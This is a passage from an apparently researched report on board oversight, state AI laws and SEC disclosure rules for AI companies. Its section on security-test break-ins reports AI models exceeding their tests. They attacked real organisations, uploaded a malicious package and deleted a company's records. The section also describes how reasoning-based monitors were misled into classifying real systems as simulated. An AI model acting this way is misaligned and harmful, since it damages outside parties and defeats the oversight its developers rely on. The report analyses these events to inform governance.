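Anthropic's public purpose adds little to its directors' personal liability. Under section 365 of the Delaware Code, failing to balance the three interests does not count as bad faith unless the charter provides otherwise. Shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty if they together own 2% of the shares. At a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. At the middle of the price range in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), $2 million would buy about 27,000 shares. An ordinary oversight claim would still face the futility rule, and a board with a majority chosen by disinterested trustees would look unusually well placed to decide impartially whether to sue the founders.

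OpenAI's arrangements are more explicit about stopping a release. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept control of the business when it restructured in October 2025. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. This power was among the terms on which Delaware's attorney general accepted the restructuring. The committee's chair does not sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings and see its papers. Managers brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases. By contrast, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in 2024 that the board she served on had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

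Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, whose board also oversees businesses such as advertising and self-driving cars. DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) assigns reviews of dangerous capabilities to internal councils of managers. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) assigns release decisions to a leadership team, which should not release a model it rates "high" risk and should stop developing one it rates "critical." Neither framework reserves the release decision for a committee of directors. Founders also hold most of the shareholder votes at both Alphabet and Meta, so they could vote out a director who blocked a release against their wishes at the next election.

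### Break-ins during security tests

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can hack. The model must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic runs the test without the model's usual cyber safeguards to measure the worst it could do.

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that models had gone beyond their tests and broken into the real systems of three organisations. It found the cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs. According to the test instructions, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, an outside company that runs tests for Anthropic, had left the connection open.

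In September Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident, from January. The four incidents involved four models and seven runs of about 10 to 34 hours each. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copying user data in bulk and deleting records. In its recorded reasoning, the model identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. An unreleased research model stopped after concluding in its reasoning that the target was real, but it carried on in most of Anthropic's reruns.

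In its July announcement, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept stating that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that it had relied too heavily on those statements. It now found two forms of misalignment, or behaviour that departs from what the developer intends. The models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and they took harmful actions to finish a narrow task. When staff reran the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

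Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to hide their actions, coordinate with other agents or pursue goals of their own. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to attack anything and more safeguards are running. But its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%.

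### What a board needed to know, and when

The previous section's escalation rule would have sent these incidents to a committee chair within 24 hours, because the models had acted outside their permissions. But fast escalation would not have helped with the January incident, because nobody at Anthropic identified it until August. That month, staff preparing records for an outside investigation found test runs that their first search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe.

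A board in this position would have needed something different at each stage:

| Date | What happened | What directors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tests | Models were due to run without cyber safeguards on a partner's systems | Confirmation that somebody other than the partner had checked the isolation from the internet |
| By 30 July | Anthropic found three break-ins | The organisations affected, whether testing had stopped, any legal duties, and how complete the search was |
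| 4 August | Britain's AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in its own tests | An answer to whether a misconfiguration could still explain the behaviour |
| Later in August | Staff found the January incident | A correction to the first count, and a plan for a wider search |
| 31 August to September | Anthropic described alignment problems as well as security failures | A decision on what safeguards the affected models needed, with a date for retesting |

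The British report matters most here. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), UK AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, and Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. A director who had accepted the misconfiguration as the whole explanation in July had good reason to reopen the question five days later. Anthropic acknowledged both the security failure and the alignment problems on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

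Directors should also have asked whether the company's monitoring would catch a repeat. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action, caught the behaviour reliably when the company tested them on these incidents. A separate set of monitors reviews the model's reasoning afterwards. Those monitors, and any dashboard based on them, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitors to classify the systems as simulated.

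A shareholder would struggle to base an oversight claim on the first incidents without proof that directors had received an earlier warning. A repeat would put directors at greater legal risk, because they would have known of closely similar conduct, and breaking into computers without permission is a crime when a person does it intentionally. Anthropic's record of repairs would help its directors much as Boeing's record helped its directors, if the company had actually made the repairs.

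### What an outside review adds

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* presents management's case that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. On misalignment, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to do harm undetected, that severe hidden misalignment across all their behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from most remaining misalignment. The report includes a review of this argument by Claude, but directors should give the review little weight because a model's reasoning had misled one of Anthropic's own monitors.

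METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, as their best guess, but they relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave much less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

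For a board, the reason a risk is considered low matters more than agreement that it is low. Directors who believe the risk is low because monitoring works might approve a stronger model with the same monitoring. But if the risk is low because current models cannot do much damage, that reason no longer holds once the models improve. Management's report can include every relevant fact and still leave directors mistaken about which reason they are relying on.

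For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal Risk Report, and they called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact the text, though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

A second round in November was more thorough but gave the public less information. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators used extensive non-public data to examine how much AI was speeding up AI research. They agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.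 Anthropic's directors should ask for the full version, since that reason for withholding evidence does not apply to them.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risks from AI agents used inside the companies.

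A reviewer whose access depends on management still has a reason to soften criticism. A board could reduce that problem by approving the contract itself, meeting the reviewers without managers present, and requiring management's consent only where needed to protect genuine secrets. Section 141 would then probably protect directors who relied on the review in good faith, but it would not protect directors who read that monitoring was weak and quoted only the conclusion that risk was low.

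### The case for internal audit

In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, first published in 2023, the governance researcher Jonas Schuett argues that besides temporary outside evaluators, developers need a permanent team that is independent of senior managers and reports directly to the board. His reasons are that dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably, a released model is hard to control, and developers did not seem to follow ordinary good practice in managing risk. Internal auditors could find safeguards that do not work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk, and receive complaints from employees who do not trust their managers.

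Anthropic's incidents illustrate the first of these benefits. To find the problem, an internal auditor would only have needed to test whether the supposedly sealed system could reach the internet, not to understand why a model attacked a real company. Checking that a control works as described is ordinary audit work.

Staffing is a serious objection to internal audit, because few auditors can judge whether an alignment test is any good, and researchers who can may not want to spend their careers checking other people's work. But many of the important checks concern access rights, test settings and whether people followed the procedure, which don't require that expertise. The team could hire outside specialists for the rest. Audits also slow down companies that are racing each other, and a clean audit could give directors false confidence. Schuett accepts that internal audit might not be sufficient.

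Since 2023, AI laboratories have moved towards independent checking, mostly by outsiders. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025 and Meta refused to sign, accepts either internal or external assurance about the most serious risks, so a company can follow it without creating the internal audit team Schuett proposes. Anthropic's Nasdaq listing will not force it to create one either. A board that relies entirely on outside evaluators should at least assign one person to check, between evaluations, that managers have fixed the problems the evaluators found.

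### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, which include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover internal governance, outside assessments and risks from models the company uses only internally.

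The developer must also follow its framework, which makes once-voluntary promises legally binding. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The developer can change the framework, but it must publish any material change and the justification for it within 30 days.

AI developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow and includes a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. On the published facts, Anthropic's four break-ins probably would not qualify, because nobody was reported hurt and Anthropic found no concealment, so directors told only about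 legally reportable incidents probably would not have heard about them.

One provision requires large developers to give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to report dangers, and to share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's law but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Courts could still strike down either law, because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws.

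While these laws remain in force, they make an oversight claim easier to bring. Suppose a developer's framework promises an outside review before any major release. The general counsel tells the board that managers have skipped the review to meet a launch date, and the directors let the launch go ahead. In 2025 that would have been a broken promise and perhaps a bad business decision, but under SB 53 it is a knowing violation of law. Directors of a Delaware corporation have no discretion to approve such a violation, even though SB 53 is a California law and the fine is small.

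A late filing or a good-faith dispute about what the framework means would rarely support a claim, since courts look for obvious and material violations. The shareholder must also connect the breach to a loss. The $1 million fine might be the only loss if the model turned out to be harmless, but the directors' potential liability would be far larger if the skipped review would have found a fault that later caused a billion dollars of damage.

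## What companies must tell investors

California's SB 53 requires a few AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Most public companies have no such duty. None of the SEC's disclosure rules mentions AI by name, but several cover it. Most of these are items of Regulation S-K, which sets out what companies must report apart from their financial statements.

Much of the regulation depends on whether a fact is material, meaning that a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important when deciding whether to invest. Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI* (2026) reports that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, applied that test to AI in March 2026. US federal law does not generally require a company to announce material news at once, although stock exchanges' rules call for prompt release. In the EU and UK, listed companies must normally publish price-sensitive information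 as soon as possible.

### What an outage or a misbehaving model would trigger

Item 105 requires a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares a speculative or risky investment. Companies have had to include these risk factors in annual and quarterly reports since 2005, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. A retailer that runs its ordering, pricing and customer service on one supplier's model should probably disclose that dependence before anything goes wrong. The rule discourages generic warnings, so a sentence about relying on "third parties" would not be enough.

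If the supplier then failed for four days, the retailer would have to work out whether the loss was material. Suppose it normally sells $1 billion of goods a quarter and makes a profit of $50 million. Four days' sales are about $44 million, or 4% of the quarter's sales. But if the retailer keeps 40 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods, and its rent and wages continue, it loses about $18 million, more than a third of its quarterly profit. It would normally have to explain the loss in the discussion of results required by Item 303.

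Some failures that a board should hear about are too small to matter to investors. The travel insurer's baggage agent wrongly refused 212 claims of up to $500 each, or at most $106,000 in all. Racial discrimination by a lender's main scoring model would matter to investors, because the lender might face a large settlement and have to withdraw its core product.

Item 407(h) requires a company's proxy statement to describe the board's role in overseeing risk. Neither an outage nor a misbehaving model triggers the requirement. A company can usually comply by explaining how its audit committee reviews risks in general, without mentioning AI.

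Item 106, which the SEC (2023) adopted with the rule on cyber incidents, is more specific but covers only cybersecurity. A company must describe in its annual report how the board oversees cyber risks, name any responsible committee and explain how that committee learns of them. It must also disclose whether it has a process for managing cyber risks from outside service providers. This covers the risk that hackers will steal customer data from an AI supplier, but not the risk that the supplier will retire the model or that the model will give wrong answers.

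Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for reporting important events between regular reports, has the shortest deadline. A company must report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and it may not unreasonably delay that decision. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Adopts New Rules on Cybersecurity Disclosure for Public Companies* gives the example of a committee that postpones its meeting past the time it normally needs to convene.

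The definition of a cybersecurity incident excludes most AI failures. eCFR's *§ 229.106 (Item 106) Cybersecurity* defines an incident as an "unauthorized occurrence" that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the company's information systems or data. These systems include those the company uses but does not own, according to JD Supra's *SEC Issues Final Rule on Cybersecurity*, so a break-in at an AI supplier can count. An ordinary outage, such as one caused by a supplier's faulty update, probably does not count, even though it makes systems unavailable, because the update was authorised. CrowdStrike told investors that its 2024 outage was not a cyberattack.

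Incidents caused by an agent exceeding its instructions are harder to classify. The SEC explained in 2023 that an accident, such as a company exposing customer data by mistake, can be an unauthorised occurrence. An agent that published customers' records, or deleted a live database after its owner told it to change nothing, might therefore cause a reportable incident. A chatbot that invented a refund policy would not, because it would not endanger any system or data.

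| Rule | Four-day supplier outage | Misbehaving model |
|---|---|---|
| Item 105, risk factors | Yes, if the dependence is a material risk | Yes, if the possible harm is material |
| Item 407(h), board's role in risk oversight | No | No |
| Item 106, cybersecurity governance | No, apart from the supplier's cyber risks | No, apart from cyber risks the model creates |
| Form 8-K Item 1.05, cyber incidents | Only if it results from a material cyber incident | Possibly, if it exposes, corrupts or deletes data and the effect is material |

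A company must file any contract on which its business substantially depends. If such a contract ends early and the loss is material, the company must usually report this within four business days. An AI start-up that built its only product on one developer's model might have to file its contract with that developer, but a retailer would not normally have to file its standard subscription to a chatbot.

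### How many companies disclose

Counts of AI disclosure vary widely with the companies and documents studied. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed at least one material AI risk in their annual reports in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. The accounting firm EY read the 2025 proxy statements of 80 Fortune 100 companies. It found that 48% mentioned AI among the risks their boards oversee, up from 16% a year earlier, and 40% had assigned AI to a board committee, up from 11%. The companies EY studied are larger than most in the S&P 500, so its percentages probably overstate how common these disclosures are among large companies generally.

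The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee used much lower figures in December 2025. Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 40% of the S&P 500 provided AI-related disclosures, 15% disclosed something about board oversight of AI, and 60% viewed AI as a material risk. The 40% and 60% figures are hard to reconcile, since a company that considers AI a material risk should disclose it. They may come from different years or methods. Bloomberg Law's *Corporate AI Risks Unclear Absent SEC Aid, Agency Advisers Say* (2025) traces the committee's draft partly to a 2024 report by Deloitte and the University of Southern California's business school, so some of the data may have been out of date.

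None of these counts measures how many companies disclose which models or suppliers they depend on. Investors can often learn that a company considers AI a risk, but they can seldom learn how long it could operate if its supplier withdrew the model.

### The Investor Advisory Committee's recommendation

Congress created the committee to advise the SEC, which does not have to follow its advice. On 4 December 2025 it recommended that the SEC issue guidance asking companies to do three things:

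- define what they mean by "artificial intelligence", either in their own words or with an existing official definition;
- disclose what the board or a committee does, if anything, to oversee the use of AI;
- report the effects of AI, if material, separately for internal operations and for products and other matters that affect consumers.

Internal effects of AI would include job cuts, retraining and changes to financial reporting. For effects on consumers, an airline might explain how AI influences its fares. The committee wanted to fit the guidance into existing items of Regulation S-K, including Items 101, 103, 106 and 303, and to give companies up to a year to prepare.

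The SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* record that fourteen members voted for the recommendations, three by proxy, while two voted against and two abstained. The D&O Diary quoted one opponent's worry that the recommendations went in "the exact opposite direction as the Commission".

At the meeting, Atkins said he thought existing rules already kept investors informed about how AI affects companies, and urged the SEC to "resist the temptation to adopt prescriptive disclosure requirements for every 'new thing'". Commissioner Hester Peirce asked why companies that use AI differently should have to disclose in the same way. She also feared that asking about board oversight would "nudge companies to set up a superfluous AI oversight function". Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw, by contrast, called the recommendation "very helpful" in her *Remarks at the Meeting of the Investor Advisory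 Committee* (2025), but she was about to leave the SEC. The SEC does not appear to have acted on the recommendation since.

Peirce's second objection has some merit. Directors of a company with only minor uses of AI might create a needless board committee rather than publish the answer "none". The first objection is weaker, because the proposal would have let companies choose their own definition and leave out immaterial effects.

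The recommendation might also have been too narrow. The D&O Diary argues that companies should disclose the risks of AI as well as its effects, including risks from AI that other companies use. It cites a suit in which investors allege that Reddit played down the disruption to its business from Google's use of AI. The committee did not specifically ask companies to disclose which AI suppliers they depend on. Crowell & Moring suggests that the responsible board committee learn how much the company depends on major AI developers in the US, the EU and China, and that the company disclose how material a geopolitical disruption to that supply would be.

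### The 2026 review of Regulation S-K

In 2026, the SEC tried to shorten company reports. In January, SEC Chairman Atkins invited comments on all of Regulation S-K except its rules on executive pay, and complained that the regulation had grown too large (Jones Day, *SEC Chairman Atkins Signals Regulation S-K Overhaul*, 2026). In February, Atkins and James Moloney, head of the division that reviews company filings, criticised "regulation by shaming", meaning disclosure rules that press companies to adopt particular governance practices. They suggested shortening risk factors through standardised wording for common risks or protection from liability (Jones Day, *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities*, 2026).

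The SEC proposal that matters most for AI came in May. It would let most companies leave Item 105 risk factors out of their annual and quarterly reports, and would also free them from the auditor's opinion on internal controls, as Perry, Walsh and Zepralka explain in *SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure Accommodations*. The largest companies would still have to include risk factors.

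The SEC's proposal would not exempt smaller companies from Item 106. If the SEC adopts it unchanged, a mid-sized retailer would have to describe how its board oversees cybersecurity risks but would not have to include a risk factor about the AI model that runs its shops. It would still have to discuss known trends and uncertainties likely to have a material effect on its results.

In November the SEC proposed simpler rules on executive pay, which are also part of Regulation S-K, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026). Atkins has promised broader reform of the regulation.

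The two cybersecurity rules appear to remain in force as of early December 2026, and the SEC does not seem to have proposed repealing them. *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter* (Gharia, 2026) reports that five banking and securities associations asked the SEC in April to rescind both. The associations argued that Item 106 produces boilerplate that could still help attackers, and that Item 1.05 makes companies publicise attacks they are still fighting. BCLP's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures* reports that Commissioner Mark Uyeda has suggested simplifying Item 106.

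If the SEC will not rescind the rules, the associations want it to require companies to report only incidents that cause actual harm and involve systems they control. Under the control limit, a company might no longer have to file an Item 1.05 report when its customers' data is stolen from an AI supplier's servers, however serious the theft.

### Pressure from shareholders

Shareholders can ask a company to disclose more than the rules require. Under the SEC's Rule 14a-8, a shareholder who has held enough shares for long enough can put a proposal in the company's proxy materials for a vote at the annual meeting. Most proposals are advisory, but directors rarely ignore one that wins a large share of the vote.

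Several early shareholder proposals on AI won substantial support but did not pass. In 2024 the American trade union federation AFL-CIO asked Netflix and Apple to report on their use of AI and any ethical guidelines for it. The proposals received about 43% of votes at Netflix and 37.5% at Apple. A proposal that Amazon create a board committee on AI received only about 10%. Investors were much more willing to ask for information than to tell the board how to organise itself, though three votes are too few to show a general pattern.

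Proxy advisers, firms that recommend how big investors should vote, can also put pressure on directors. Under a policy added in 2025, Glass Lewis may recommend voting against directors if poor oversight or management of AI has materially harmed shareholders. It generally does not judge a board's oversight of AI unless something goes wrong. Its main rival, Institutional Shareholder Services, can oppose directors for serious failures of risk oversight in general. The advisers' influence may be declining. Glass Lewis announced in October 2025 that in 2027 it would stop issuing recommendations based on a single house policy.

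The shareholder-proposal rule, Rule 14a-8, may soon disappear. On 14 August 2026 the SEC's staff announced that they would withdraw from their traditional role of telling companies whether they could leave a proposal out. On 16 September the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind the rule, arguing that it exceeds the agency's legal authority and intrudes on state law. The public had 60 days to comment after official publication, and the proposal does not appear to be final.

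If the SEC rescinds its shareholder proposal rule, state law or a company's own governing documents would determine whether the company must include a shareholder's proposal, as WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026) explains. No US state requires companies to include these proposals, according to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*. A union fund that wanted a report on AI might have to pay for its own proxy materials, and companies would find it easier to vote other shareholders' proxies against the proposal. The SEC also wants to abolish the public notices that large shareholders file when they urge others to vote a certain way.

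Investors could still vote against directors or talk to the company privately. Large funds get meetings with directors fairly easily, so small shareholders would lose the most.

### The UK's Provision 29

Under Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code, British boards must declare in the annual report whether the company's material controls were effective at the end of the financial year. No American rule requires such a declaration. The board must also explain how it reviewed the controls, describe any that were not working effectively, and say what it has done or will do about them. The provision applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, so the first full-year declarations will cover the position at 31 December 2026 and appear in 2027.

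The declaration covers operational, compliance and reporting controls as well as financial ones, so it is much broader than the assessment under section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley. It is also less strict, because the code does not require an auditor's opinion on the declaration, and a listed company may depart from the provision if it explains why.

Each board decides which controls are material. Guidance from the Financial Reporting Council, which publishes the code, lists controls over new technologies such as AI among its examples. A lender's tests for discrimination in its main scoring model would probably be material. A company that would have to stop taking payments within hours of losing its AI fraud checker might treat its fallback plan as a material control. Controls over a tool that drafts advertisements would rarely be material.

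Like an auditor's opinion on internal controls, the declaration describes the controls on one date, so it can miss failures that the company fixed earlier in the year. But the description of the board's review might mislead investors if it left out a serious failure.

Directors who make the declaration carelessly have some protection from personal liability. Under section 463 of the Companies Act, a director must compensate the company for a false statement in the directors' or strategic report only if the director knew it was false or was reckless about it. A director who declared controls effective after reading that nobody had tested them would run a real risk of liability.

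### When a statement about AI creates liability

US investors usually sue over misleading statements under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main anti-fraud rule. They must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about a material fact, and that the statement caused their loss. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot base such a claim on pure silence, even if another rule required the company to speak. They can still sue over half-truths, statements that mislead because of what they leave out.

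A company that says nothing about its AI oversight is therefore safer from these suits than one that boasts about it. Vague praise, such as "robust governance", is also fairly safe, because judges often dismiss it as talk that investors do not rely on. Specific claims are riskier. If a proxy statement says that a committee reviews every high-risk AI system each quarter, anyone with the committee's minutes can check whether it did.

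Shareholders can often obtain those minutes under Section 220. Coleman and colleagues point out that the same board records can support or defeat both a securities claim and an oversight claim. They add that the company's AI inventory becomes the baseline for judging its public statements. They recommend that one person check every public claim about the company's AI against the latest internal technical assessment before the company publishes it.

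Risk warnings can also mislead investors. In 2023, a federal appeals court held that investors could sue Facebook over a risk factor that presented the misuse of users' data as a possibility when it had already happened. The Supreme Court agreed to review the ruling but dismissed the case without deciding it. An insurer would invite a similar suit if it warned that its AI "may" wrongly deny claims after its directors had read three reports that the AI was doing so.

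Forecasts receive special protection if the company adds meaningful cautions, but statements about current facts do not. If a lender announces that AI "now approves 70% of our loans and will approve 90% next year" when the true current figure is 40%, the forecast's protection does not cover the false statement about the present. Coleman and colleagues warn that combining a forecast and a current fact in one sentence can remove the protection.

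Investors have sued Upstart, a lending platform that uses AI to assess borrowers, more than once over its statements about its AI. Law360's *AI Governance Tips For Avoiding Securities Suits* describes a recent class action in a California federal court as a sign that shareholders as well as regulators now scrutinise statements about AI. In an earlier case, a federal judge in Ohio ruled in 2023 that investors could pursue claims over some of Upstart's specific statements about how well its model performed, but dismissed claims over others. The ruling shows that a company whose product is an AI model can face a securities suit if it describes the model's performance too confidently and the model then disappoints, although it did not establish that any of Upstart's statements were false.

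The SEC has brought cases over exaggerated AI claims as well. In January 2025 it settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. The SEC found Presto had not disclosed that another company owned and operated the speech-recognition technology in the systems it first deployed. Presto later claimed that its own version had eliminated human order-taking, although the vast majority of orders still needed human help. Presto agreed not to repeat the violations but paid no penalty.

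Presto's first misstatement is particularly relevant to companies that buy AI, because it hid Presto's dependence on a supplier. A company that describes a rented model as "our proprietary AI" makes the same mistake. A lawyer could catch that mistake before publication if the inventory entry named the underlying model.

The SEC may bring more such cases despite its opposition to new AI rules. In October 2026, its enforcement director, David Woodcock, said that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures amid worries about a bubble, and that "enforcement will be present" where companies do not disclose material information accurately (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*).

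The degree of fault required differs a great deal between these claims and an oversight claim:

| Claim | Who brings it | Fault required |
|---|---|---|
| False statement in documents for a share offering (Section 11 of the Securities Act) | Investors who bought those shares | None for the company; directors escape if they took reasonable care |
| Misleading statement in selling shares (Section 17(a)(2) of the same act) | SEC | Carelessness |
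| Misleading statement to investors generally (Rule 10b-5) | Investors or the SEC | Knowledge or recklessness |
| Failure of oversight | Shareholder on the company's behalf, or the company itself | Bad faith |

Section 11 is the most dangerous of these for a careful but trusting director. It makes every director at the time of the offering personally liable for material errors in the registration statement, unless the director can show that they investigated reasonably or, for parts an expert certified, that they had reasonable grounds to trust the expert. A Delaware exculpation clause does not protect directors from this liability. Directors of an AI developer going public, as Anthropic applied to do in October 2026, should therefore check the company's statements about model safety with unusual care.

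Zurn kept securities claims and oversight claims apart in the 2026 Boeing ruling, and either kind could succeed where the other fails. Suppose the health insurer's committee promised investors quarterly reviews of its claims model but, acting in good faith, carried out only two in a year. The insurer might have misled investors, but its directors would have a good defence to an oversight claim. If the directors had instead ignored three reports of unlawful denials, and the insurer had told investors nothing about its AI or its compliance with the law, the oversight claim would be strong and a Rule 10b-5 claim would probably fail.
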